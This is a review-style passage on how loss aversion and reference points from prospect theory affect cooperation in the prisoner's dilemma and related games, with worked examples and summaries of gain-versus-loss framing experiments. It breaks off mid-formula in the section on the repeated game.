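# Loss aversion and reference points in strategic games, and their effect on cooperation

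## The value function, the reference point and the games

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. According to the theory, people value an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, often what they already have, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. They count anything above that point as a gain and anything below it as a loss.

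Kahneman and Tversky studied people choosing alone among lotteries. Game theory deals with situations in which each person's payoff also depends on what others choose. In many of its best-known games, two players would both do well by cooperating, but temptation or fear gives each a reason not to. Economists and psychologists have asked whether players who see their payoffs as gains and losses cooperate more or less than players who simply want the highest payoff, and the answer varies with the game. In the most famous of these games, the prisoner's dilemma played once, the value function alone gives a player no reason to change their choice, so any effect on cooperation must come from something else.

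### Three games

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player chooses without knowing the others' choices. In the simplest case, two players can each cooperate (C) or defect (D), so there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R for mutual cooperation (the reward), P for mutual defection (the punishment) and S for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff).

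| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | S |
| Player defects | T | P |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Which combinations are equilibria depends on the order of the four payoffs. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* (Kuper-Smith and Korn, 2025) uses three such orders.

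In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Because this is true for both players, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer R to the P they get.

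The stag hunt swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that R > T > P > S. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does the same and worst if the other goes after a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on whether they trust the other to cooperate.

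Chicken swaps the bottom two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: T > R > S > P. Two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves, which counts as cooperating, loses face. If neither swerves they crash, so P is the worst outcome. The equilibria here are lopsided, with one player defecting and the other giving way. (Both the stag hunt and chicken also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise.)

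Neither the stag hunt nor chicken has a dominant action, so a player's best choice depends on p, the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating brings pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting brings pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal at the threshold belief

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Kuper-Smith and Korn used the numbers 7, 5, 3 and 2 for a prisoner's dilemma in their first experiment. The same numbers give a stag hunt if R = 7, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Then p* is 1/3, and a player should cooperate if the other is more than one-third likely to do so. They give a game of chicken if T = 7, R = 5, S = 3 and P = 2. The threshold is again 1/3, but a player should now cooperate if the other is less than one-third likely to do so, because a driver who is fairly sure that the other will swerve does better to keep going.

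### The value function

In all of this the payoffs stand for what the players want. Prospect theory inserts a step between the payoff x and the choice, a value function v that turns the payoff into the value the player feels. In the form that Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use, with the reference point r written out, it is

v(x) = (x − r)^α if x ≥ r,

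v(x) = −λ(r − x)^β if x < r.

Tversky and Kahneman introduced this power function in 1992 and reported medians of 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for λ. Discussions of "loss aversion" often conflate the formula's three components.

The reference point r determines what counts as a loss. A payoff of 3 is a gain to someone who compares it with 0, but a loss to someone who expected 4. In most applications r is the status quo, but the theory does not specify it, so researchers have to choose a reference point when they apply the theory to a game.

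The parameters α and β set the curvature of the value function. When they are below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. This makes people cautious about gains. At α = 0.88, a sure gain of 3 has a value of 2.63, while an even chance of 6 or nothing has an average value of only 2.42. For losses the order reverses, so people gamble because an even chance of losing 6 is less painful than a sure loss of 3. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers and found diminishing sensitivity on average. The curvature is often slight, however. *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) found value functions close to straight lines.

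The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the slope of the value function for losses divided by its slope for gains, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. With λ = 2 and no curvature, a person will accept a coin toss that could lose them 10 only if it could also win them more than 20. When the function is curved, its slope varies with the size of the gain or loss, and Booij and colleagues note that researchers have no commonly accepted definition of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman in effect compared the pain of losing one unit with the pleasure of winning one, −v(−1)/v(1) when r is zero. Others take the ratio of the two slopes at the reference point, or require losses to hurt more than equal gains please at every size. With the power function, the pain of losing x is λx^(β − α) times the pleasure of winning it. This ratio equals λ for any x if α and β are equal, but otherwise depends on the size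 of the stake, and even on whether it is counted in euros or cents. Estimates of λ from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. The definitions agree when there is no curvature, which is one reason to leave it out of worked examples.

Loss avoidance differs from loss aversion. Kuper-Smith and Korn define it as a fixed penalty b on any loss, whatever its size, so a loss of 1 counts as 1 + b and a loss of 100 as 100 + b. On a graph of the value function, loss aversion appears as a kink at the reference point and loss avoidance as a vertical drop. A loss-averse person has an extra motive to make a loss smaller, but loss avoidance adds no such motive once a loss of some size is certain.

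Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The 1992 version weights ranked outcomes rather than single ones. This rules out preferring an option that is worse in every eventuality, so the result on dominance below still holds.

### How large is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 is the median estimate from a sample of only 25 people. Booij and colleagues record that these participants received a fixed payment or none at all, whatever they chose. The later estimates in their literature survey range from 1.07 to 3.2. Their own estimate, from a representative sample of 1,935 members of the general public, is 1.6.

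Two meta-analyses give different averages for the loss-aversion coefficient. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used a much narrower set of studies for their meta-analysis, published in 2024. The version they circulated in 2018 reported a mean of 1.31, with a lower confidence limit of 1.1, and only six of 19 studies had found significant loss aversion.

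Much of the dispute concerns the bets that experimenters offer. In a common design, participants accept or reject a series of 50-50 bets to win one amount or lose another, and the researcher estimates λ from their choices. Experimenters who expect loss aversion tend to offer larger gains than losses, because otherwise participants would reject nearly every bet. If the gains run up to 40 and the losses only up to 20, a gain of 10 is among the smaller gains, while a loss of 10 is a mid-sized loss. A participant who compares gains with other gains and losses with other losses will therefore reject a 50-50 bet to win or lose 10, even without being loss averse. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that estimated loss aversion can disappear, or even reverse, when the experimenter changes the ranges. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply to critics of that experiment,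 defends the finding and concludes that λ estimated in this way is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

Yechiam and Zeif took the objection further in their 2025 re-meta-analysis, *Loss aversion is not robust*. According to Kuper-Smith and Korn's summary of this line of criticism, loss aversion is absent or much weaker when the possible gains and losses are symmetric. That is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' observation that few features of a study's design were associated with substantially different estimates, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

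Sceptics of loss aversion have also run experiments. In *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, Zeif and Yechiam (2025) offered 400 online workers an even bet to win or lose the amount they had just reported in a number task, typically around half a dollar. Anyone with a λ above 1 and no curvature should refuse such a bet, but 80 per cent accepted it. The sums were tiny, though, and the money was a windfall, which, as the two note, may have reduced participants' aversion to losing it. In five earlier studies with symmetric gains and losses and 2,001 participants, the same pair found no loss aversion for small amounts. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Moderating Loss Aversion*, because the pair did reproduce an earlier team's finding of loss aversion when they kept that team's design.

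Stake size does not seem to explain everything, either. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023), a reply to these critics, reports significant loss aversion at both small and large stakes, with only a slight decline at small ones. But its estimates of the coefficient range from 1.25 to 1.45, much closer to the critics' estimates than to 2.25.

Individuals also vary widely around any average. Brooks and Zank (2004), in *Attitudes on Gain and Loss Lotteries*, classified 17 of 31 economics students as loss averse and 8 as loss seeking, and could not classify the other 6. Chapman, Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with 3,000 people in total, representative of the United States population, and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted bets with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students,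 had classified 70 to 90 per cent of participants as loss averse. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain its high rate in student samples.

A λ of 2 is a defensible round number based on the largest meta-analysis, though critics would consider it too high. It also keeps the arithmetic simple. A smaller λ that is still above 1 weakens the effects below without changing their direction, while a λ under 1, which describes a loss seeker, reverses them.

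### Why defection stays dominant

Consider a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma who meets three conditions. The value function v is strictly increasing, so that a higher payoff always has a higher value. The reference point is a fixed number that does not depend on what anyone does. And the player cares only for their own payoff. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the advantage of defecting over cooperating is

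V(D) − V(C) = p[v(T) − v(R)] + (1 − p)[v(P) − v(S)].

Because v is increasing and T is above R, v(T) is above v(R), so the first bracket is positive. The second is also positive, because P is above S. The weights p and 1 − p are never negative and add up to one, so the expression is positive for every p. Defection therefore remains dominant, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

Prospect theory's value function meets the first condition for any positive α, β and λ. Above the reference point, value rises with the payoff. Below it, a higher payoff means a smaller loss, and every loss ranks below every gain. Adding a fixed penalty for losses does not change this ranking. So no degree of loss aversion or loss avoidance, and no fixed reference point, can turn a selfish and consistent defector into a cooperator in this game.

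The proof uses only the order of the payoffs. A value function preserves that order but changes the distances between payoffs. Let T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, and suppose the player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so p = 1/2. In raw payoffs, defection is worth (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and cooperation (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, an advantage of 1.5 for defection. Now set r = 4 and λ = 2, with no curvature. T and R become gains of 3 and 1. P and S are 1 and 2 below the reference point, and doubling these losses gives −2 and −4. Defection is now worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 and cooperation (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the advantage grows to 2. The increase comes entirely from the case in which the other player defects. In that case defection saves the player one unit of payoff, which counts double because both outcomes are below the reference point.

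With r = 4, the advantage is 1 + λ/2. This is about 1.66 at Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's λ of 1.31, and about 2.13 at Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Curvature in the value function reduces the advantage to 1.76 when all three of Tversky and Kahneman's medians are used.

Moving the reference point also changes the results, and it affects loss aversion and loss avoidance differently. The table keeps the same four payoffs and the evenly matched opponent. One column shows loss aversion with λ = 2, and the other shows loss avoidance with a penalty of b = 4, the values Kuper-Smith and Korn chose for their simulations.

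| Reference point | Payoffs that count as losses | Advantage of defecting, loss aversion | Advantage of defecting, loss avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | S | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | P, S | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | R, P, S | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | all | 3 | 1.5 |

The game is in the gain domain at r = 1, where every payoff is a gain, and in the loss domain at r = 8, where every payoff is a loss. Under loss aversion, the incentive to defect strengthens steadily as r rises from 1 to 8. Under loss avoidance, it jumps at values of r where the player's choice can determine whether they suffer a loss. At r = 2.5, defecting guarantees no loss, and at r = 6, only defecting can avoid one. At r = 4, the player suffers a loss exactly when the other defects, so the penalty applies equally to both actions and cancels out. Experimenters usually set up the comparison by subtracting a fixed amount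 from every payoff, which has the same effect as raising the reference point by that amount.

### Where the value function can still matter

Every entry in the table is positive, as the proof requires, so a player who always picks the better option defects in every case. Behaviour can change only if one of the assumptions fails.

People make more mistakes and waver more when two options are close in value. Modellers represent this with a noisy choice rule, in which the probability of cooperating falls along an S-shaped curve as the advantage of defecting grows. Kuper-Smith and Korn use such a curve and set its midpoint so that half of all players cooperate when every payoff is a gain. Under this rule, raising the advantage of defecting from 1.5 to 2 lowers cooperation from 50 to about 38 per cent. With λ = 1.31, cooperation would fall only to about 46 per cent. Most predictions that loss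 aversion will reduce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma need a rule like this, even when their authors don't state it.

A player may also care about the other person, adding a fraction θ of the other player's value to their own. With raw payoffs and θ = 0.5, defecting on a cooperator scores 7 + 1 = 8 and cooperating scores 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so defecting is still better. If both players' payoffs are instead valued as gains and losses, with r = 4 and λ = 2, defecting on a cooperator scores 3 − 2 = 1, because the other player's loss is valued at −4, while cooperating scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating scores −4 + 1.5 = −2.5 and defecting scores −2 − 1 = −3. Cooperation is now better in both cases, which makes it the dominant action. Loss aversion can therefore favour cooperation when it extends to other people's losses, whereas it has the opposite effect on a selfish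 player who chooses noisily.

A player who will meet the same partner again weighs the gain from defecting now against the cooperation they may lose later. That comparison depends on the differences between the payoffs T, R and P, which the value function alters.

The same holds for games without a dominant action, where the threshold belief is a ratio of payoff differences. In the stag hunt with R = 7, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, taking r = 4 and λ = 2 raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2. A hunter who thinks the other has a 40 per cent chance of cooperating would hunt the stag on raw payoffs but the hare if losses count double. This switch requires neither noise nor sympathy. In the corresponding game of chicken, the threshold rises by the same amount, but cooperation is the better choice below it, so giving way becomes attractive over a wider range of beliefs.

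Finally, the reference point may change. Waldner and colleagues note that it can reflect past rewards or expectations, and that in most real strategic settings it shifts with earlier results, comparison with others or aspirations. If a player expects one outcome when planning to defect and another when planning to cooperate, the two actions no longer share a reference point. The proof compares v(T) with v(R) on a single scale, so it then fails at its first step, and in some models a loss-averse player may even choose a dominated action.

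## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma, played for gains and for losses

Subtracting a large enough constant from every payoff of a prisoner's dilemma turns a game for gains into a game for losses. Defection stays dominant for a selfish player, so any effect on cooperation must come from noisy choice, concern for the other player or something outside the value function.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people cooperate less over losses than over gains. Ispano and Schwardmann (2017), in *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, conclude from earlier reviews that there is no clear effect in the prisoner's dilemma. De Dreu and McCusker (1997), in *Gain-Loss Frames and Cooperation in Two-Person Social Dilemmas*, counted 18 studies of social dilemmas and negotiations, of which eight found less cooperation over losses, four found more and six found no difference. They suspected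 that losses make some people cooperate more and others less.

### How motives could reverse the effect

Their argument combines loss aversion with interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. According to that theory, people respond to a transformed version of the game, in which each outcome is worth a weighted sum of their own payoff and the other player's. Individualists give the other player's payoff a weight of 0, prosocial players 1 and competitors −1.

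With T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2 again, the joint payoff is 10 if both players cooperate, 9 if only one does and 6 if neither does. A prosocial player, who looks at this total, therefore does better by cooperating, by 1 against a cooperator and by 3 against a defector. The table gives these differences for each motive, along with their average against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The last column applies λ = 2, without curvature, after every payoff has moved below the reference point.

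| Motive | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Average, gains | Average, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | defection by 2 | defection by 1 | defection by 1.5 | defection by 3 |
| Prosocial | cooperation by 1 | cooperation by 3 | cooperation by 2 | cooperation by 4 |
| Competitor | defection by 5 | defection by 5 | defection by 5 | defection by 10 |

Moving the game into losses doubles every lead. A player who always picks the better option behaves as before, but one who chooses noisily makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the average lead of cooperation, negative when defection leads. Moving from gains to losses then lowers individualists' cooperation from 18 to 5 per cent and raises prosocial players' from 88 to 98 per cent. In a population with equal numbers of the two types, overall cooperation barely changes,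 from 53 to 51 per cent, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that losses make no difference.

The calculation for prosocial players assumes that they double the other person's losses as well as their own. If they doubled only their own, cooperating with a cooperator would leave them 4 worse off and the other player 3 better off, and cooperating with a defector would leave them 2 worse off and the other player 4 better off. Cooperation's average advantage would shrink from 2 to 0.5, and prosocial players would cooperate less over losses. There is some evidence that people do take the other's losses into account. In *Frames of reference and cooperative social decision making*, De Dreu, Emans and Van de Vliert (1992) had 56 students make 24 choices and varied whether each party faced gains or losses. Students cooperated more when the other person faced losses,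 but only if they themselves faced gains. The effect did not appear when both faced losses, as both players do in the game considered here.

### Three experiments on social motives

De Dreu and McCusker tested their prediction in three experiments, all with one-shot games and no feedback. In the gain version of the first game, T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the loss version they were 0, −1, −3 and −4. The other games used different payoffs but kept the same differences between them. Participants in the gain version started with no points and won some, while those in the loss version started with points and lost some. Points became tickets in a lottery for cash prizes of 50 guilders (about $33), or $20 in the third experiment.

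In the first experiment, 81 students at the University of Groningen first chose nine times among three ways of dividing points with a hypothetical other person. One question offered 50 points for oneself and 20 for the other, 40 and 0, or 40 and 40. The first option gives the chooser the most points, the second the largest advantage over the other person, and the third the largest total. Students who made the same type of choice at least six times were classified as individualists (30 students), competitors (26) or prosocials (18). The researchers left out the remaining seven. Each student then played four prisoner's dilemmas.

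In the other two experiments, the researchers assigned the motives through the payment rule. A participant's number of lottery tickets depended on the two players' combined points, on their own points alone, or on their own points minus the other's. The final sample in the second experiment was 94 Groningen students, who each played 16 games. In the third, 94 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each played 12 games, and the researchers excluded three of them.

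These are the percentages of cooperative choices, first in the gain version and then in the loss version:

| Motive | Experiment 1 (measured) | Experiment 2 (paid for) | Experiment 3 (paid for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 53, 75 | 72, 89 | 68, 85 |
| Individualist | 39, 14 | 47, 27 | 30, 12 |
| Competitor | 17, 20 | 13, 20 | 23, 13 |

Prosocial players cooperated more over losses and individualists less, as predicted. Competitors were also expected to cooperate less, but none of their differences was statistically significant. De Dreu and McCusker suggest that competitors cooperated so rarely over gains that their cooperation could not fall much further, which fits the large advantage of defection in the calculation above. In the first two experiments, participants' stated expectations of the other player did not differ between the gain and loss versions, so they cannot explain the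 pattern.

The evidence is weaker for people who are prosocial by disposition than the table suggests. Only the first experiment measured dispositions, and it had nine prosocial players in each version. The difference of 22 percentage points between the versions was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In the other two experiments, "prosocial" participants were given tickets for every point that either player kept, so cooperating earned them more. The other player's points were in effect their own, so the assumption about other people's losses held automatically. Those experiments show that people followed their incentives more closely when points were at risk, but not that losses make people with a prosocial disposition more cooperative.

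The paper also has two smaller problems. In the first experiment, the same choices left players in the loss version with six points fewer than players in the gain version. In the third, the reported averages are not quite consistent, since the overall average for individualists, 1.26 cooperative choices out of 12, is lower than both of the averages it should combine, 3.62 and 1.40.

De Dreu and McCusker also had two judges classify the instructions given to participants in the 18 earlier studies. All six studies without an effect had neutral instructions. Seven of the eight that found less cooperation over losses had told participants to look after their own outcomes. These studies match closely, but the four that found more cooperation fit less well. One had told participants to win at the other's expense, which should have had the opposite effect or none. The researchers classed the other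 three as prosocial because of a suspected norm or because participants had met beforehand.

The prosocial pattern could also arise without loss aversion. Ispano and Schwardmann point out that someone who strongly dislikes unequal outcomes may want to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. Such a person has no dominant action and faces a gamble on what the other player will do. If people take more risks over losses, as diminishing sensitivity implies, they may cooperate more when playing for losses, even with λ = 1.

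In *Gain-loss framing effects in dilemmas of trust and reciprocity*, Evans and van Beest tested the broader claim that losses make people respond more strongly to payoffs, and found the reverse. They collected 7,464 decisions about whether to trust another person and 2,723 about whether to repay trust. When the outcomes were losses, people's decisions to trust depended less on the expected value of trusting, and their decisions to repay trust depended less on how much they could earn by betraying the other person. A value function that doubles every difference should have had the opposite effect in these games too, although they were not prisoner's dilemmas.

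### Less cooperation when losses leave players poorer

*Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports a more uniform effect in China. Participants cooperated less over losses than over gains in all three main studies.

In the first study, 237 people recruited online received a participation fee of ¥40 and played eight games, four for gains and four for losses. In one gain game, T, R, P and S were ¥16, ¥12, ¥8 and ¥4. Each loss game was a gain game with a constant subtracted from every payoff. The researchers drew one game at random and added the gain to the fee or deducted the loss from it. Participants cooperated in 49.7 per cent of the gain games and 35.7 per cent of the loss games. In about 21 per cent of the pairs of corresponding games, participants cooperated over gains and defected over losses, and in under 7 per cent they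 did the reverse. Increasing every gain and loss by ¥10 or ¥20 did not detectably change the gap in cooperation.

Each person in the first study saw both versions of the game, so the contrast between them might have caused the effect. In the second study, 264 new participants therefore played only one game each, and 58.3 per cent cooperated when playing for gains, compared with 43.9 per cent when playing for losses. The third study used the first study's design with another 237 people, and the cooperation rates were 46.1 per cent for gains and 34.3 per cent for losses.

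Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in motives and beliefs. Before playing, participants in the third study chose among four ways of dividing money or losses with their partner, and predicted what the partner would do in each game. They chose the self-interested division 48 per cent of the time for gains and 63 per cent for losses, and expected defection 55 per cent of the time for gains and 64 per cent for losses. In a statistical model, these two changes accounted for most of the fall in cooperation, and the remaining direct effect was not significant. Beliefs mattered mainly because people who had become more selfish also expected more selfishness from others.

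This is quite different from De Dreu and McCusker's explanation, in which a loss strengthens the effect of a motive without changing the motive itself. In their second and third experiments, losses did not change the motives that participants reported, although the payment rule had largely fixed those motives in advance. The Chinese result has a weakness too, because the four divisions on offer were the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, which made the measure of motive very close to the choice it was meant to explain.

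Other evidence on whether losses make people more selfish is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Fiedler and Hillenbrand in which people dividing money were less generous over losses. Ispano and Schwardmann found no such difference. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, tested a related but different contrast between describing a choice as giving and describing it as taking. The description changed behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect when one person divided the money. That suggests a larger role for beliefs than Sun and colleagues found.

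The Chinese and Dutch experiments also differed in how much money the players ended up with. In the example Sun and colleagues give, each player starts with a fee of three tokens. Mutual cooperation earns each player two tokens in the gain version and loses each one token in the loss version, so they leave with five tokens or two. In a compensated design, which De Dreu and McCusker approximated, players in the loss version start with more, so the same choices lead to the same final amount. The Chinese participants in the loss version therefore faced losses and also ended up with less money than those in the gain version who made the same choices. Either could have reduced their cooperation.

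In a supplementary study, Sun and colleagues ran both designs with 521 participants. Without compensation, cooperation was 57.4 per cent over gains and 39.7 per cent over losses. With compensation, the rates were 46.9 and 41.2 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Sun and colleagues suggest that a better starting position encourages cooperation and offsets the effect of the losses. But the gap between gains and losses did not differ significantly with and without compensation (p = 0.173), so the study does not establish that compensation changes it.

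### Does a person's own loss aversion predict cooperation?

If loss aversion causes the fall in cooperation, the fall should be greatest among the most loss-averse people. Sun and colleagues tested this in their third study by asking participants how large a possible gain they would need to accept a possible loss of ¥20, and then to accept an increase in that loss from ¥20 to ¥50. They combined the two answers into an index that rises with λ, although a person with λ = 1 scores 1.3 on it. The gap in cooperation between gain and loss games was not significantly larger among people with high scores (p = 0.494).

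That is evidence against a simple loss-aversion account. But measures based on a couple of hypothetical gambles are noisy, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Also, if De Dreu and McCusker are right, a high λ should increase cooperation among prosocial players and reduce it among individualists, so the two effects could cancel out in a test that does not separate the groups.

To look for a relationship between loss aversion and cooperation, experimenters in Bonn had 96 students choose whether to cooperate in 11 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in P, the payoff for mutual defection. Most students cooperated when P was low and switched to defection as it rose. The experimenters tried to predict each student's switching point from the student's loss aversion (λ), risk aversion, generosity when dividing money, and estimate of how many others would cooperate.

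Neither loss aversion nor risk aversion on its own predicted when a student switched, but optimism about other people did. Students who expected more of the others to cooperate switched later. Loss aversion became significant only once the model included all the other motives and an interaction between loss aversion and risk aversion. The experimenters conclude that the prisoner's dilemma involves several motives at once, each of which can hide the effects of the others. They may be right, but a relationship that appears only in a model with this many terms, fitted to fewer than 100 people, needs replication. Theory also gives a reason to expect λ to have little effect in a game played for gains, since λ does not enter the calculation if every payoff lies above the reference point.

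### Changing the payoffs instead

Moving the game into losses leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged, so its effect can be compared with the effect of changing those differences directly. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 1,993 participants. They varied the temptation to defect on a cooperator, (T − R)/T, the risk of cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P, and the efficiency gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R. Eight games covered every combination of high and low levels of the three, with R fixed at 500 units of experimental currency and every payoff positive.

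In the largest experiment, 1,609 online workers each played one of these eight games once. Cooperation ranged from 47 to 64 per cent across the games, averaging about 59 per cent in the four with a high efficiency gain and 52 per cent in the four with a low one. Temptation and risk had no significant effect. In the other two experiments, one with British students and one with online workers, participants played all eight games. Higher temptation reduced cooperation in both groups, but risk still made no difference. The efficiency gain affected cooperation in all three experiments.

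The efficiency gain also matters to the prosocial player in the calculation above. Cooperating rather than defecting raises the joint payoff by 2R − (T + S) against a cooperator and by (T + S) − 2P against a defector. The average of the two is R − P, whatever T and S are. So we would expect the finding of Gächter and colleagues if many cooperators care about the joint payoff. The lack of any effect of risk, however, counts against the idea that fear of the sucker's payoff keeps people from cooperating, at least when that payoff is still a gain.

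Their high-efficiency games had an R − P of 300, three times that of the low-efficiency games, and this raised cooperation by about 8 percentage points. Sun and colleagues found gaps of 12 to 14 points between gains and losses in their main studies without changing any difference between payoffs. De Dreu and McCusker's gaps were 17 to 25 points among prosocial players and individualists. The samples and stakes differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, it would be odd if doubling the felt differences between payoffs had a larger effect than tripling a real one, which is another reason to doubt that the value function fully explains the gaps.

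### Real losses, windfalls and the mix of players

People may treat losses on paper differently from losses of money. Berger (2006), in *Cooperation in a Prisoners Dilemma with Losses*, had 136 students in Germany play for real money with T = −€2, R = −€4, P = −€5 and S = −€7. Most had earned their stake in a difficult quiz that paid the top half €15 and the others €10. Partners sat in different rooms and chose by taking money out of a purse, so neither their partners nor the experimenters could tell who had made which decision.

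The students first played the game once hypothetically, and 45 per cent cooperated. When they then played for real money, 28 per cent did. Hypothetical choices can evidently overstate cooperation, although the hypothetical round always came first, so practice may have changed some students' minds. Hypothetical stakes cannot explain the disagreement between the other experiments, because De Dreu and McCusker attached real prizes or payments to their games, as did Sun and colleagues.

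Berger argues that losses and strict anonymity bring behaviour closer to the game-theoretic prediction of universal defection. The experiment had no gain version, so it cannot show what the losses contributed. The relative sizes of the payoffs might alone explain the low cooperation rate. R − P was only a fifth of T − S, so mutual cooperation offered little advantage over mutual defection. Gächter and colleagues' student sample faced no losses, yet cooperated at rates of only 28 to 38 per cent in the four games where that share was similarly small.

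Participants may also not experience a loss as a loss if the experimenter has just given them the money. They may still compare their final amount with the nothing they had on arrival, so that every outcome is a gain. De Dreu and McCusker acknowledged that it would be better for participants to play with their own money, but ruled this out for ethical and practical reasons. Berger found that 25 per cent of students who had earned their stake cooperated, compared with 33 per cent of those who had received it as a windfall. The difference was not significant, and it came from the students who had earned their money and had seen the other participants beforehand, of whom only 15 per cent cooperated. Among students who never saw each other, 16 of 48 cooperated in each condition.

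The size of the endowment may matter more than where it comes from, at least at first. *Creating a Domain of Losses in the Laboratory* (Sorensen, 2018) used a different game, modelled on vaccination, in which a costly safe option also benefits others. No outcome was negative for players who started with 25 units, but some were for players who started with 7. Over the first five rounds, players with 25 units chose the safe option 41 to 43 per cent of the time, and those with 7 chose it 33 per cent of the time. In the next five rounds the difference nearly disappeared. One-shot experiments capture only the first reaction, which may be the most sensitive to how the experimenter presents the money.

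The remaining explanation, the mix of motives favoured by De Dreu and McCusker, accounts well for experiments that find no average effect but does not fit the Chinese results. In the game with payoffs of 16, 12, 8 and 4, defection leads by 4 on average for an individualist, and cooperation leads by 4 for a prosocial player. Loss aversion doubles both leads, so the average cooperation rate should not change if there are equal numbers of each type. Sun and colleagues' participants were close to evenly split. Over gains, they chose the self-interested division 48 per cent of the time and nearly always chose the equal, prosocial one otherwise. Yet their cooperation fell by 12 percentage points when they played for losses. The mix of motives could produce such a fall only if the mix itself changed between the two versions, as Sun and colleagues believe it does.

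## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, and loss aversion can strengthen that reason.

### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma and, after each round, play it again with probability δ. This probability is called the discount factor because it also measures how much a payoff in the next round counts now. Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

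A player who keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). One who defects receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

This δ* is the critical discount factor, the lowest weight on the future at which the threat can sustain cooperation. With T = 7, R = 5 and P = 3, it is 0.50. At that weight, cooperating forever is worth 10, and defecting is worth 7 now plus 3 for all later rounds combined, also 10. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in δ* because a player receives it on neither path. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment.

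Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, give the same condition for a game in which only one player can exploit the other. They explain that researchers get a testable prediction from it by assuming that people cooperate more often when the condition is easier to meet. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes this assumption as a common reading of δ*. The assumption goes beyond what the theory proves, since permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is.

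### How loss aversion changes the condition

A player who values payoffs as gains and losses replaces each payoff with its value:

δ* = [v(T) − v(R)]/[v(T) − v(P)].

This assumes that the player values each round separately, from the same reference point, and adds up the discounted values. With r = 4, λ = 2 and no curvature, T and R become gains of 3 and 1, and P becomes −2. The critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 2/5 = 0.40, so cooperation is easier to sustain. In the one-shot example with the same numbers, the average advantage of defecting rose from 1.5 to 2.

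The two results are compatible because mutual defection spares a player the sucker's payoff in a single round but is the punishment for defecting in the repeated game. Loss aversion makes this punishment harsher by widening the gap between R and P from 2 to 3, while the temptation to defect, T − R, remains 2.

For any reference point between P and R, the formula becomes

δ* = (T − R)/[(T − r) + λ(r − P)],

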